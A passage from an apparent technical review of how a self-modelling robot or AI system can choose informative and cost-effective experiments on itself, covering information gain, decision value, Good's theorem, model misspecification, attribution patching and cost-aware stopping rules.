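| Outcome | Random actions, modelling at the end | Random actions, modelling after each | Actions chosen by disagreement |
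|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean error of the self-model, undamaged robot | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

With so few runs, the difference between 13 and 8 correct body plans could easily be due to chance. The difference in average error is much stronger evidence. The disagreement policy's average error was about seven standard errors lower than the alternating random policy's before damage, and about four lower after the researchers removed the lower part of one leg. Alternating between acting and modelling brought no clear benefit when the actions were random, so the improvement seems to come from the choice of actions.

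The robot then used its best self-model to walk, with a clear forward motion that random movements did not produce. After the damage, the researchers had it keep its inferred body plan and vary only the sizes of its limbs, and it found a new gait. Across the 30 runs, self-models that disagreed more tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.425. Disagreement was therefore a useful but rough sign of error, and a low level of it did not guarantee accuracy.

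In Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*, Bongard explained that the robot must use so few actions because a planetary rover cannot try hundreds of thousands of movements, when it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff. The same article reports 20 minutes between movements, so the method needed fewer physical tests but much more computation time.

### The T-Resilience comparison

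Seven years later, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, questioned whether a damaged robot should rebuild its self-model at all. Their six-legged robot, with 18 motors, kept a simulation of its undamaged body and never corrected it. Instead, it learned which ways of walking performed differently in reality than in the simulation, and avoided them. If a leg broke, the robot would find that gaits relying on it did not work as predicted, without identifying the leg as the cause.

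Koos and colleagues compared T-Resilience with their own version of Bongard's method on an undamaged robot and after three kinds of damage, with five runs for each. T-Resilience needed 25 tests and about 20 minutes. On the undamaged robot, its gaits went at least six times as far as those from Bongard's rebuilt self-model. Koos and colleagues report that Bongard's method found no working gaits after damage, but their figures show that with an unpowered middle leg, it covered about a third of T-Resilience's distance under one of the two limits they used.

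They identified two causes. Some of the rebuilt self-models had the wrong body shape, and even a good simulation could produce gaits that made the real robot fall over or walk backwards. They noted that only about half of the runs in the 2006 study had led to a correct self-model, and that related work in simulation had needed 600 to 1,500 tests to find one consistently. A complete run of the self-modelling method took about 250 minutes, but its tests used the robot for only 3.6 minutes, compared with 6.3 for T-Resilience.

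Koos and colleagues' results show that the most informative experiments for building a self-model may not be the most useful ones for getting a robot to walk, since a policy can use its tests on parts of the body that don't matter for the task. The results don't show that choosing actions by disagreement is worse than choosing them at random, because the study compared whole recovery methods, which differed in what they learned and how they used it, on a more complicated robot.

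The T-Resilience method chose each test on the robot at random from the current set of candidate gaits. Koos and colleagues had tried other ways of choosing in preliminary experiments and found no significant improvement. However, the search kept improving the candidates, so a random draw already came from a promising set.

### When the best single experiment is a poor start

The robot used a one-step policy, choosing each action as if it were the last. Such a policy can overlook experiments that are informative only in combination.

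Suppose the system is testing whether units 3 and 17 push its output in the same direction. Each is equally likely to push it up or down, independently of the other. Testing unit 3 alone shows its direction but leaves the answer as uncertain as before, so the test gives 0 bits of information about the question. The same is true of testing unit 17 alone. Running both tests answers the question and gives 1 bit. A one-step policy scores each test at zero, so it ranks any experiment with even a slightly positive score above them. This can happen with any kind of informative test. The synergy failure in Tomaszewski's study had a different cause, since the policy there did not score information at all.

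*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) identifies a condition that rules out this kind of failure. The condition, called adaptive submodularity, is that the expected benefit of an experiment never increases as the system sees more results. The paper proves that if this holds and no experiment has a negative expected benefit, a greedy policy, which always takes the experiment with the largest expected immediate benefit, achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best policy could achieve with the same number of experiments.

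The two direction tests violate the condition, because testing unit 17 is expected to give no information before the system has tested unit 3, and 1 bit afterwards. Information gain can also violate it in much more ordinary cases. In the earlier example of a pair with a 1.1% chance of being redundant, the joint test had an expected gain of 0.027 bits. If the result points to redundancy, repeating the test on a new batch has an expected gain of 0.19 bits, because the system is now less certain whether the pair is redundant. The guarantee therefore may not apply to a policy that scores experiments by information gain.

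The system can avoid the problem by asking a broader question. There are four possible combinations of directions for units 3 and 17. If the system scores a test by the total probability of the combinations it rules out, either test rules out half of them, so the policy runs one and then the other. With noise-free results, this objective satisfies the condition. More generally, if θ includes everything that determines the results apart from independent noise, two tests together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. The problem appears when the system is trying to learn only some summary of θ, such as whether a particular pair is redundant. Learning about the whole of θ avoids it, but the system will also run tests on facts irrelevant to its question.

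Another way is to look further ahead. A policy could score sets of two experiments, but there are 37,950 ways to choose two of the 276 pair tests, and the number rises quickly for longer plans. Barlas and Salako study policies that do this planning in advance. A reinforcement-learning program is trained on simulated experiments to learn a rule that aims for the most information from the whole series, and the rule can then choose each real experiment almost instantly. The rule's quality depends on the simulations, which a system experimenting on itself would have to produce from its self-model.

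### When the self-model is wrong

Every score in this section comes from the self-model. If that model has the wrong form, the policy can make confident predictions about the very experiments that would expose the error.

Suppose a self-model has a term for every unit and every pair, but none for triples. If three units back each other up, switching off any one or two of them scores 0. The self-model therefore predicts 0 for switching off all three, and its uncertainty about that prediction becomes very small as results accumulate. The expected information gain of the triple test falls towards zero, so the policy never runs the one test that would show the prediction is wrong. An ensemble would not help if all its members lacked terms for triples, because they would all make the same prediction.

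Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, observe that a wrong model does damage twice, first when the system uses it to choose the data and again when the system fits it to them. One of their test problems fits a straight line to results that follow the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x². Suppose x can range from 0 to 4. The most informative places to measure a straight line are the two ends, because small errors there change its slope least. The curve has a height of 1 at both ends, so the system concludes that the line is flat and x has no effect, even though the curve rises to 3 in the middle. Further measurements at the ends make the system more certain of this wrong conclusion.

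Tang and colleagues divide the resulting error into three parts. Write f* for the truth, f̄ for the best model of the chosen form and f̂ for the model that the system has learned. The average squared error over the cases of interest is then:

mean[(f̂ − f*)²] = mean[(f̄ − f*)²] + mean[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 × mean[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The first part comes from the form of the model, and no choice of experiments can reduce it. The second comes from learning the wrong version of that model. The third is positive if these two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative if they partly cancel out. The best straight line is flat at a height of 2.33 and has an average squared error of 0.36. The line from the two ends has an error of 2.13, about six times as large, and all of the increase comes from the second part. With random selection across the whole range, the error would approach 0.36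 as the number of measurements grew, so random selection would eventually beat the policy that maximises information.

Tang and colleagues therefore multiplied the expected information gain by two terms, one favouring experiments that resemble the cases on which the model will have to perform, and the other favouring experiments where the errors are likely to cancel out. In the straight-line problem, adding the resemblance term alone beat both random selection and plain information gain, and adding both terms worked best. The full method also had the lowest error in two other problems, locating hidden sound sources and modelling how a drug passes through the body, even though it chose the experiments that least resembled the test cases in both. So an unrepresentative sample, which Tomaszewski blamed for the informed rule's poor result, is not always harmful, because its effect depends on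 how it interacts with the model's errors.

A self-model can also be wrong about the noise. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, studied a system that chose 30 places to measure a signal to locate the signal's two sources. With a correct model, the measurements soon clustered around both sources. When some measurements were corrupt and the model did not account for this, the standard policy explored poorly and failed to locate the sources. A system that experiments on itself could fail in the same way if an intervention sometimes disturbs the components that record the result.

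Their remedy gives less weight to results that look corrupt, both when the system updates its beliefs and when it chooses the next experiment. With this change, the policy found both sources. Applying the robust analysis to experiments chosen by the standard policy gave worse predictions, so the choice of experiments mattered as well as the analysis. But the robust method also slows learning. In a drug-dosing problem, it did worse than the standard method when the model was correct, and in the search for the sources, the standard method performed well when its noise model was only slightly wrong.

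A more pessimistic approach assumes that the model is wrong in the way that makes the experiment least informative. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) does this by treating the choice of experiment as a game against nature, which may change the model within a limit. Without this limit, nature could make every result irrelevant to θ and reduce every score to zero. The designer has to set the limit, and *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, lists how to do so as an open problem for methods of this kind.

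The review also describes using one model to choose experiments and another to learn from them. A self-experimenting system could choose its tests with a large self-model that allows for triples, and fit a smaller one that is easier to use. It would then sometimes test a triple even when the smaller model left little uncertainty about it. But the review calls such approaches "at best a partial solution", since they depend on someone being able to build a better model. The same difficulty affects policies that a system learns in simulation. Barlas and Salako found that some training methods, particularly those using dropout or ensembles, produced policies that were more robust when the real experiments differed from the simulated ones, but they tested only differences between related models.

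A system can also reserve part of its budget for tests chosen at random, without using the self-model. If the self-model predicts a range for each result, the system can check how often results fall outside it and will soon find out if the ranges are too narrow. This works well for common errors but badly for rare ones. In a network with 24 components, 100 random tests of three components each would have only a 5% chance of including any particular three-way backup.

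## Choosing experiments by the decisions they could change

Expected information gain counts every bit equally, whether or not anyone will use it. Decision value instead scores an experiment by how much its result is expected to improve a later choice. For example, an AI system that is about to delete two of its modules needs to know whether each can compensate for the loss of the other. It may be just as uncertain about many other things that make no difference to the deletion.

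### What a test is worth

Let U(a) be the expected payoff of action a on the system's current beliefs, and U(a | c) its expected payoff once the system has seen result c. The decision value of an intervention I is the expected payoff of the best choice after the result, minus that of the best choice now:

DV(I) = average over c of [max over a of U(a | c)] − max over a of U(a)

Statisticians call this the expected value of sample information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the idea to Schlaifer, who in 1959 measured it as an expected gain in money. For people who care about risk, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) used the increase in expected utility, while Howard (1967) used the most a person should pay for the information. The definitions agree when the person choosing is risk-neutral, as in the example below.

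A system is deciding whether to permanently remove modules A and B. With probability 0.9 both are dispensable, and removing them gains 10 by saving compute. With probability 0.1 they back each other up, and removing both loses 60. Keeping them is worth 0. Removing them has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so without a test the system should remove them.

A perfect joint test would let the system remove the modules only when they are dispensable, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Removing them without testing has an expected value of 3, so the decision value of the test is 9 − 3 = 6. All of that value comes from the 10% chance that the test shows the modules are needed, in which case the system would keep them and avoid losing 60.

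The joint test provides 0.47 bits of information. Suppose modules C and D are equally likely to be the one that handles long inputs, and the operator will keep both either way. A perfect test of which module does so provides 1 bit, but it is worth 0 because no choice depends on the result. A policy based on expected information gain would run this test before the joint test.

With many options, the system can compare tests using the knowledge gradient, a policy from operations research. It applies decision value one step at a time, choosing the test that is expected to raise the estimated payoff of the best option the most. If the estimates are Gaussian, the score for testing an option that is not currently the best is:

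KG = s × [φ(d/s) − (d/s) × (1 − Φ(d/s))]

Here d is the gap between this option's estimate and the best estimate, s is the predicted standard deviation of the change the test would make to this option's estimate, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions.

In Tomaszewski's Experiment C, the learner had to choose the least damaging of six pairs to switch off. Suppose the best pair has a predicted consequence of 0.05, two others have 0.07 and 0.11, and a test would typically move either of those two estimates by 0.02. If both tests are equally noisy, they give the same number of bits of information. But the knowledge gradient is 0.0017 for the pair at 0.07 and 0.000008 for the pair at 0.11, about 200 times less, because a test is very unlikely to make the pair at 0.11 look like the best choice.

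### Asking about one quantity

Decision value can be hard to compute, because the system has to solve its decision problem again for every result it might see. This is slow if the decision is a long plan. As a compromise, the system can keep the formula for expected information gain but count only the uncertainty about one chosen quantity, z.

If z is whether A and B back each other up, the joint test scores 0.47 bits and the question about C and D scores 0. This choice of z eliminates the irrelevant question, but the score still does not depend on the size of the payoffs. If removing a needed pair lost 5 instead of 60, the joint test would still score 0.47 bits, but its decision value would fall from 6 to 0.5.

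Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied this compromise to causal models in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others and by what equations. An experiment in their method, GO-CBED, sets one or more variables to chosen values and records the rest, much as a self-experiment sets a unit's output to zero. The user supplies the question, such as how variables 5 and 6 would respond if someone set variable 3 to 10.

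The method trains two neural networks together in simulation. Each round samples many possible causal models and computes the true answer to the question in each. The first network chooses a series of interventions, and the second uses the results to assign probabilities to possible answers. Training adjusts both networks so that the true answers receive higher probabilities. This maximises a lower bound on the information gained about the answer, z, over the whole series, so the first network can learn to run an experiment that is useful only in combination with a later one.

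Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training the two networks together may lead the first to choose experiments whose results are easy for the second to interpret. The bound can't exceed the true information gain, but it may underestimate the gain more for some policies than for others.

In the simplest test, the model had six variables with known connections, and each policy ran ten experiments. A policy trained to learn all the model's parameters learned more about them than the goal-oriented policy did, but was much worse at answering the question about variables 5 and 6. It favoured interventions on variables 1 and 2, while the goal-oriented policy favoured 2 and 3.

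Zhang and colleagues then hid the connections and used ten variables with nonlinear equations. Each experiment ran for ten stages of three interventions. The goal-oriented policy gained more information about the question than either random selection or a policy trained to discover the connections, and its predicted answers were closer to the truth. On simulated gene networks based on the bacterium *E. coli*, the three policies were about equal at first, but the goal-oriented one did better after the third stage. Each synthetic comparison used only four random seeds, so the consistency across problems is better evidence than the exact size of any one gap.

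The method also works when the goal is to learn the whole network of connections. With 30 variables and 15 stages, averaged over ten seeds, it did better than random selection and three earlier methods. In networks where a few variables have most of the connections, its F1 score was about 0.75, where 1 means finding every real connection and no false ones.

GO-CBED assumes that the causal model has no loops and no hidden common causes. An ordinary feedforward network has no loops, and a system that can read all its units should miss few common causes. Training is a bigger obstacle because it needs simulated systems that resemble the real one. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic and partly synthetic models. They found that performance degraded gradually when the simulations were somewhat wrong, but they list a large mismatch as a limitation.

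### Learning only what the best plan needs

A system often wants to find a good plan, and the relevant facts depend on which plan turns out to be best. Mehta and Neiswanger (2022), in *An experimental design perspective on model-based reinforcement learning*, therefore measured information about the optimal trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that an ideal controller would follow. Their method, BARL, models the environment with a Gaussian process and scores each possible observation in three steps:

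1. It draws many versions of the environment that fit the data so far.
2. It plans the best trajectory in each version.
3. It calculates how uncertain the observation's result is now, and subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain if one of those trajectories were known.

The score is high where knowing the best trajectory would make the observation much easier to predict. Because mutual information is symmetric, making the observation gives just as much information about the best trajectory.

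Mehta and Neiswanger tested BARL on five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a field of lava pools and regulating the pressure of a fusion plasma. It needed less data than the other methods on nearly every task, often by orders of magnitude. But most of those methods had to collect data by running whole episodes, while BARL could query any state directly. The fairest comparison is with a policy that could also query any state and chose those where the model was most uncertain. That policy did well on the simpler tasks but poorly on a two-jointed arm.

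BARL's model was more accurate than the other policy's at the points the controller needed for planning, but less accurate at points drawn at random from the whole space. A policy of this kind could therefore lose to its rivals on a test like Tomaszewski's, which averaged the error over held-out pairs, because it favours data that is useful for planning.

An AI system deciding which of its modules to remove could use the same steps. It would draw many plausible self-models, find the best set of removals under each, and run the test that best distinguishes between those sets. Like GO-CBED, this would not fully account for the stakes, because the system could run many tests to find out which of two sets is marginally better when their payoffs are almost the same. Zhang and colleagues mention work by Huang and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to decision value by training a policy to maximise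 the gain in utility itself.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In the two-module example, removal is the better choice as long as the probability of a backup is below 10/70, or about 14.3%. The system starts at 10%. A result that raises the probability to 13% is real information, but the system would remove the modules anyway. If the joint test gives a wrong result with probability e, its decision value is 6 − 15e up to an error rate of 40%, and zero from there on:

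| Chance of a wrong result | Information (bits) | Decision value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 3 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 45% | 0.003 | 0 |

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate it and examine its conditions. Let θ measure the amount of information, with θ = 0 for none, and let q(y | s) be the probability of seeing result y when the true state is s. The theorem assumes that these probabilities change smoothly as θ rises from zero, and that with very little information the best action stays close to a₀, the best action with none, whatever the result. The value of the first small amount is then:

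V′(0) = Σₛ p(s) u(a₀, s) × Σ_y dq(y | s)/dθ = 0

The second sum is zero because the probabilities of all the results must add up to 1, so a rise in one means a fall in another. Moving probability between results doesn't change the payoff if every result leads to the same action.

If information has any value under these conditions, its value must therefore rise faster at some amount above zero than it does at zero. Chade and Schlee note that a buyer would then buy either a substantial amount of information or none. They give an example in which each additional observation is worth more than the one before.

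A one-step policy can miss useful combinations of tests here too. A single joint test with a 40% error rate is worth 0, but two independent ones are together worth 0.72, because the system would keep the modules if both tests indicated a backup.

The theorem has important exceptions. If the system were exactly at the break-even point of 14.3%, even weak evidence would change its choice, and a test that was wrong 45% of the time would be worth 0.86. A test that rarely finds anything can also be valuable if what it finds is decisive. For example, a short test might reveal the backup only 3% of the time, when the batch contains the right input, and never raise a false alarm. It provides about 0.01 bits of information, the same as the test with a 40% error rate, but it is worth 0.1 × 0.03 × 60 = 0.18.

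*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition under which the marginal value of information starts at zero, whatever the payoffs. The condition depends only on how the results relate to the truth. When it fails, there is some decision for which the marginal value starts above zero.

Radner and Stiglitz's result may therefore reflect bad tests more than the nature of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, proves that if the chooser can get each amount of information in its most useful form, the first small amount always has positive value and each further amount adds no more value than the one before. The proof relies on mixing experiments. Instead of running a weak test every time, the system could run a perfect test one time in 45. The average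 information is still 0.01 bits, and the average value is 6/45, or 0.13. If the information comes in its least useful form, however, the first small amount is worth nothing for almost any starting beliefs.

A system experimenting on itself can choose its interventions but not the form of every result. When it can choose, Whitmeyer's argument favours testing a few pairs thoroughly over testing many pairs so weakly that no result could change a decision.

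### Decisions nobody has thought of yet

Calculating an experiment's decision value requires a list of possible actions and their payoffs. The LessWrong post *Value of Information Four Examples* says that when choosing a career, for example, specifying the options is probably harder than picking one. The same is true for an AI system that may face repairs, upgrades and new tasks that nobody has yet described.

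If the system can at least guess how likely a decision is, it can include that decision in the average. The 50/50 question about C and D had no value because the operator was certain to keep both. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of having to remove one of them later, with a gain of 10 for removing the right one and a loss of 10 for removing the wrong one. Guessing would then gain 0 on average and knowing the answer would gain 10, so the test is worth 20% of 10, or 2, today.

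When an AI system can't guess which decisions an experiment might affect, it can reasonably choose by expected information gain instead. José Bernardo showed in 1979 that expected information gain is the decision value of an experiment for an agent that reports probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Such an agent benefits from learning about anything it has to report on. Learning about the whole self-model therefore helps with many decisions the system can't foresee, though it is rarely the best preparation for any one of them.

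There is a good case for using most of the budget on tests that inform known decisions and reserving some for general exploration, with those tests chosen by expected information gain or at random. This would also give the system a sensible way to choose when every available test has a decision value of zero. How much to reserve depends on how well the operator can foresee the system's future. BARL's model, for example, was accurate only where its task required, so much of its advantage could disappear if the task changed.

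### Good's theorem

In the two-module example, the decision value was never negative, even for very unreliable tests. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

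The proof compares choosing now with choosing after the result:

max over a of Σ p(c) U(a | c) ≤ Σ p(c) × max over a of U(a | c)

On the left side, the system must pick one action for all results, while on the right side it can pick the best action for each result and can still pick the same one every time. In the example, the left side is 3 and, with a perfect test, the right side is 9. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the theorem to evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain.

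Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain that a "free" observation has no costs in money, time or lost opportunities, and does not affect anything that the success of the chooser's actions depends on. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds that the chooser must have the same actions available afterwards, update its beliefs correctly and still choose the action with the highest expected utility. These conditions usually hold when someone looks up a fact, but a self-experiment can break any of them because it changes the system that will make the choice.

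### How a self-experiment can break the conditions

Running a test can make an action unavailable. Suppose the operator allows permanent changes only during a short maintenance window. If the joint test outlasts that window, the system ends up with 0 instead of the 3 it could have had by removing the modules immediately.

The test can also change the payoffs. Schwarz gives the example of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel, but not after learning who the villain is. Similarly, if a network keeps learning while A and B are switched off, its other modules might learn to compensate, so that removing A and B later saves less compute. If the gain falls from 10 to 3, testing first is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, less than removing the modules without a test.

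Damage to the chooser is harder to handle. A joint test known to be wrong half the time does no harm, because the system will ignore it. But if switching off A and B also disturbs the component that records the result, the system may treat the test as perfect when it is actually wrong half the time. It would then remove the modules whenever the record showed they were dispensable, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5, compared with 3 without the test.

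Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler failure, in which an observer doesn't know exactly what they have observed. A hand on an unmarked clock can point in 60 directions, and a glance narrows it down only to the true position and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the observer is left with 52, 53 and 54, so even looks twice as likely as odd. An even position likewise has two odd neighbours, so an observer who looks before betting on odd or even will always favour the losing bet. They can't correct for this because they don't know which three positions they have been left with. The example is controversial, since many people think we can always tell what our evidence is. A system that stores its results as numbers can usually reread them, so it seems less vulnerable to this problem than a person, provided the test hasn't affected the part that does the reading.

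The theorem can fail for a chooser who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, even when the record is accurate. Ahmed and Salow show that some such choosers would prefer not to learn a free fact before choosing, because they expect that learning it would lead them to choose an option they now reject. Whether these preferences are rational is disputed.

According to Wheeler, Bayesians have traditionally replied that all the apparent exceptions involve a hidden downside to learning. This reply works well for the maintenance window and the lost savings, since the system can estimate both and subtract them from the value of the test. It works less well for damage to the chooser, because the system would have to estimate the damage in advance and can't rely on itself to notice it afterwards.

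Ahmed and Salow argue for a weaker principle, that a rational agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, even if it never learns the answer. The system could apply this by having a separate program run the joint test, compare the outputs and remove A and B only if the difference was below a limit the system had set beforehand. The system would then not have to read the result or make a choice while its own components were switched off.

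## Counting costs and deciding when to stop

Good's theorem covers free information, but every self-experiment has a cost. An AI system therefore has to weigh each test's value against its cost, and stop when no remaining test is worth running.

### What a self-experiment costs

The most obvious resource an experiment uses is compute. In Tomaszewski's Experiment C, the learner carried out 80 interventions on 12,000 inputs each, so it ran the altered network 960,000 times before making any decision. This takes little time for a network with 24 units, but would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

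Testing can also take a system out of service. If only one copy is running, it can't do its normal work reliably while some of its components are off. Testing a second copy avoids the interruption but needs more hardware.

A robot's motors wear out a little with every movement, and a software trial that looks reversible may leave a lasting change. When Tomaszewski first tried the repair method on CIFAR-10, the brief training after each repair updated the whole network and shifted the running averages that it uses to scale its activations. As a result, repairs that were meant to be reversible changed the undamaged network's behaviour by more than the study allowed. Tomaszewski solved this by freezing the averages and retraining only the repaired parts. A lasting change also adds work, because any earlier tests that it has made out of date have to be rerun.

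Finally, the system spends computation on choosing the test, which can cost more than the test itself.

The system needs a common unit to add up these costs and subtract them from a payoff. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds of computing time to raise a model's accuracy by 0.01. Each second is then worth 0.00001 in accuracy. The exchange rate is a judgement about what matters, so the operator has to supply it. If the system doesn't know a test's cost in advance, it can use the expected cost.

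### Net value and value per unit cost

Suppose the joint test of modules A and B costs 2, in the same units as the payoffs from removing them. The system could instead run an approximate test that costs 0.5 and is right 80% of the time:

| | Joint test | Approximate test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 | 0.5 |
| Information (bits) | 0.469 | 0.105 |
| Decision value | 6 | 3 |
| Net value (decision value minus cost) | 4 | 2.5 |
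| Decision value per unit cost | 3 | 6 |

The joint test has the higher net value, but the approximate test has twice the value per unit cost. The better choice depends on what else the system could do with the budget.

If this is the only decision and the system can run only one of the tests, it should maximise net value. Choosing the approximate test would save 1.5 in cost but lose 3 in decision value. If the system instead has a fixed budget of 10 and twenty separate pairs of modules like A and B, it should maximise value per unit cost, because it could run either five joint tests, worth 30 in total, or twenty approximate tests, worth 60.

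Sometimes neither rule is enough. With the same budget and eight pairs, five joint tests are worth 30 and eight approximate tests are worth 24, but four of each are worth 36. The system can find such a mixture by assigning each unit of budget a value, λ, equal to what that unit could gain elsewhere. The net values are then 6 − 2λ for the joint test and 3 − 0.5λ for the approximate one. The joint test is better if λ is below 2, the approximate test is better if λ is between 2 and 6, and neither is worth running if λ is above 6. With eight pairs, λ is 2 and the two tests have equal net value, so the system should use both.

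This comparison assumes one test per pair. The system could also run the approximate test first, then run the joint test only if the result justified it.

### Approximate tests in neural networks

Running a joint test on 3,000 inputs instead of 12,000 would cut the compute by three quarters but make the result noisier.

Gradients can save much more. In activation patching, a standard test in interpretability, a researcher replaces one component's activation with the activation it has on a contrasting input, then measures how much an output score changes. Each component needs its own run on every prompt, and a single layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, has 14,336 neurons. Attribution patching estimates the same effects by multiplying two numbers for each component:

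estimated effect = gradient of the score × change in the activation

A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the components, so the compute needed hardly depends on how many there are.

The estimates can be poor because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a patch or an ablation is a large one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimated effects of connections in a network were about twice as large as the true effects and correlated only weakly with them (R² = 0.27). In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task and found that the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the true effects.

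They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, and corrected for it using second derivatives. For GPT-2 on a name-completion task, one correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3%, but took ten backward passes per component instead of one. For Pythia-410M, another small model, a single correction on the same task raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps brought it down to 18%. The system can save compute by correcting only the estimates that look unreliable, which in one comparison gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the compute.

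### Why gradients miss redundancy

Suppose unit 3 and unit 17 back each other up. Let a be 1 when unit 3 is on and 0 when it is off, let b do the same for unit 17, and let the output be:

y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The output is 1 if at least one unit is on and 0 if both are off. When both are on, the gradients with respect to a and b are 1 − b and 1 − a, which are both 0. Attribution patching therefore correctly predicts that switching off either unit alone has no effect. But it estimates the effect of switching off both as 0 + 0 = 0, when the output actually falls from 1 to 0.

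First-order estimates give J = 0 for all 276 pairs, just like the additive rule in Tomaszewski's study, because the estimated change in output for a pair is always the sum of the estimates for its two units. (Tomaszewski's consequence score squares the change in the output, so a system would have to estimate the change for each input before squaring it.) These estimates omit the cross-derivative, which measures how the effect of one unit depends on the other. Including it gives exactly the right answer in this example. Zhang and Wang's correction leaves out the cross-derivatives because the usual tools for finding circuits rank components one at a time.

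A gradient-based test could therefore look accurate in the two-module example and still be worthless. It would always indicate that the modules are dispensable, which is correct 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the approximate test. But a result that never varies provides 0 bits and can't change the decision, so its decision value is 0.

The estimates can also miss single components. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes. Attention may already be saturated, so that a small change has almost no effect, or large positive and negative effects may cancel out. The paper proposes fixes for both and a check for components that were still missed. The researcher sets aside the components that seem important from the estimates, then patches random subsets of the rest together. If these tests have little effect, the rest are unlikely to include many important components. The subsets should be random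 because any rule based on the estimates could miss the same components.

### Using a few exact tests to correct many estimates

An exact test gives the true effect of one component and shows how wrong its estimate was. If other estimates are wrong in a similar way, the system can correct them too. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, divided the components of a layer into eight groups by the size of their estimated effects and ran exact tests on a random sample from each group. They added the median error to the estimate for every untested component. They used the rest of their 256 exact tests per layer on the components with the largest estimates.

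On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only for exact tests of the largest estimates. The best policy here combined random and targeted tests, each for a different purpose. The correction had to come from a random sample. Calculating it from the components with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings, because those components did not represent the others. Tomaszewski suspected that the informed rule had the same problem but did not test this directly.

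The savings also depended on the task. On the name-completion task, exact testing alone took 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the error down to 1% of the total effect, while the combined method took 2.1 seconds. On a grammar task, exact testing alone was faster, reaching the target in 0.4 seconds compared with 1.3 for the combined method.

### Where improvement per unit cost goes wrong

A system often runs tests to find the best of many options, such as the module whose removal would save the most. Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for such searches that model the value of each option, usually with a Gaussian process, and use the model to pick the next test. A common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which an option will beat the best one found so far, counting 0 if it does not. When tests differ in cost, the most popular approach is to divide expected improvement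 by cost.

Choosing by this ratio is right for some problems. Suppose the system needs one repair that works and can try two unrelated candidates. The first has a 60% chance of working and costs 3 to try, while the second has a 20% chance and costs 0.5. The chances per unit cost are 0.2 and 0.4, so the system should try the second one first. The average total cost in that order is 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9, compared with 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2 in the opposite order. *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies for Black-Box Optimization* (2019) proves that a policy based on this kind of ratio minimises the expected time to a first success.

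The ratio can fail badly when successes differ in size. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier proof that it can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it spends too much of the budget on low-cost options of little value. Suppose the budget is 10 and testing one module would use all of it, with a 40% chance of finding that removing the module would save 100. The expected improvement per unit cost is 4. Hundreds of other modules each take 0.1 to test and would save anything between 0 and 1, which gives a ratio of 5. A policy that uses the ratio tests one of these first and then has too little budget left for the large test. It saves less than 1, when the large test would have saved 40 on average.

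Ranking tests by this ratio also ignores the overall level of costs. If every test has the same cost, the order is the same whether that cost is 0.0001 or 1,000,000. Only the size of the ratio shows when to stop, because once every ratio is below 1, each test costs more than its expected gain. Still, Xie and colleagues note that the ratio works well on many practical problems, and a leading software package for Bayesian optimisation uses it as standard.

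### Weitzman's rule for Pandora's boxes

The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in 1979. In his version, a searcher faces a set of closed boxes, each of which contains an unknown reward and costs something to open. The searcher knows the probability of each possible reward in every box, can open as many boxes as it likes, and keeps the best reward it finds. The rewards are independent, so opening one box gives no information about the others.

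Weitzman's rule gives each box x an index, g, which solves:

average of max(0, reward of x − g) = cost of opening x

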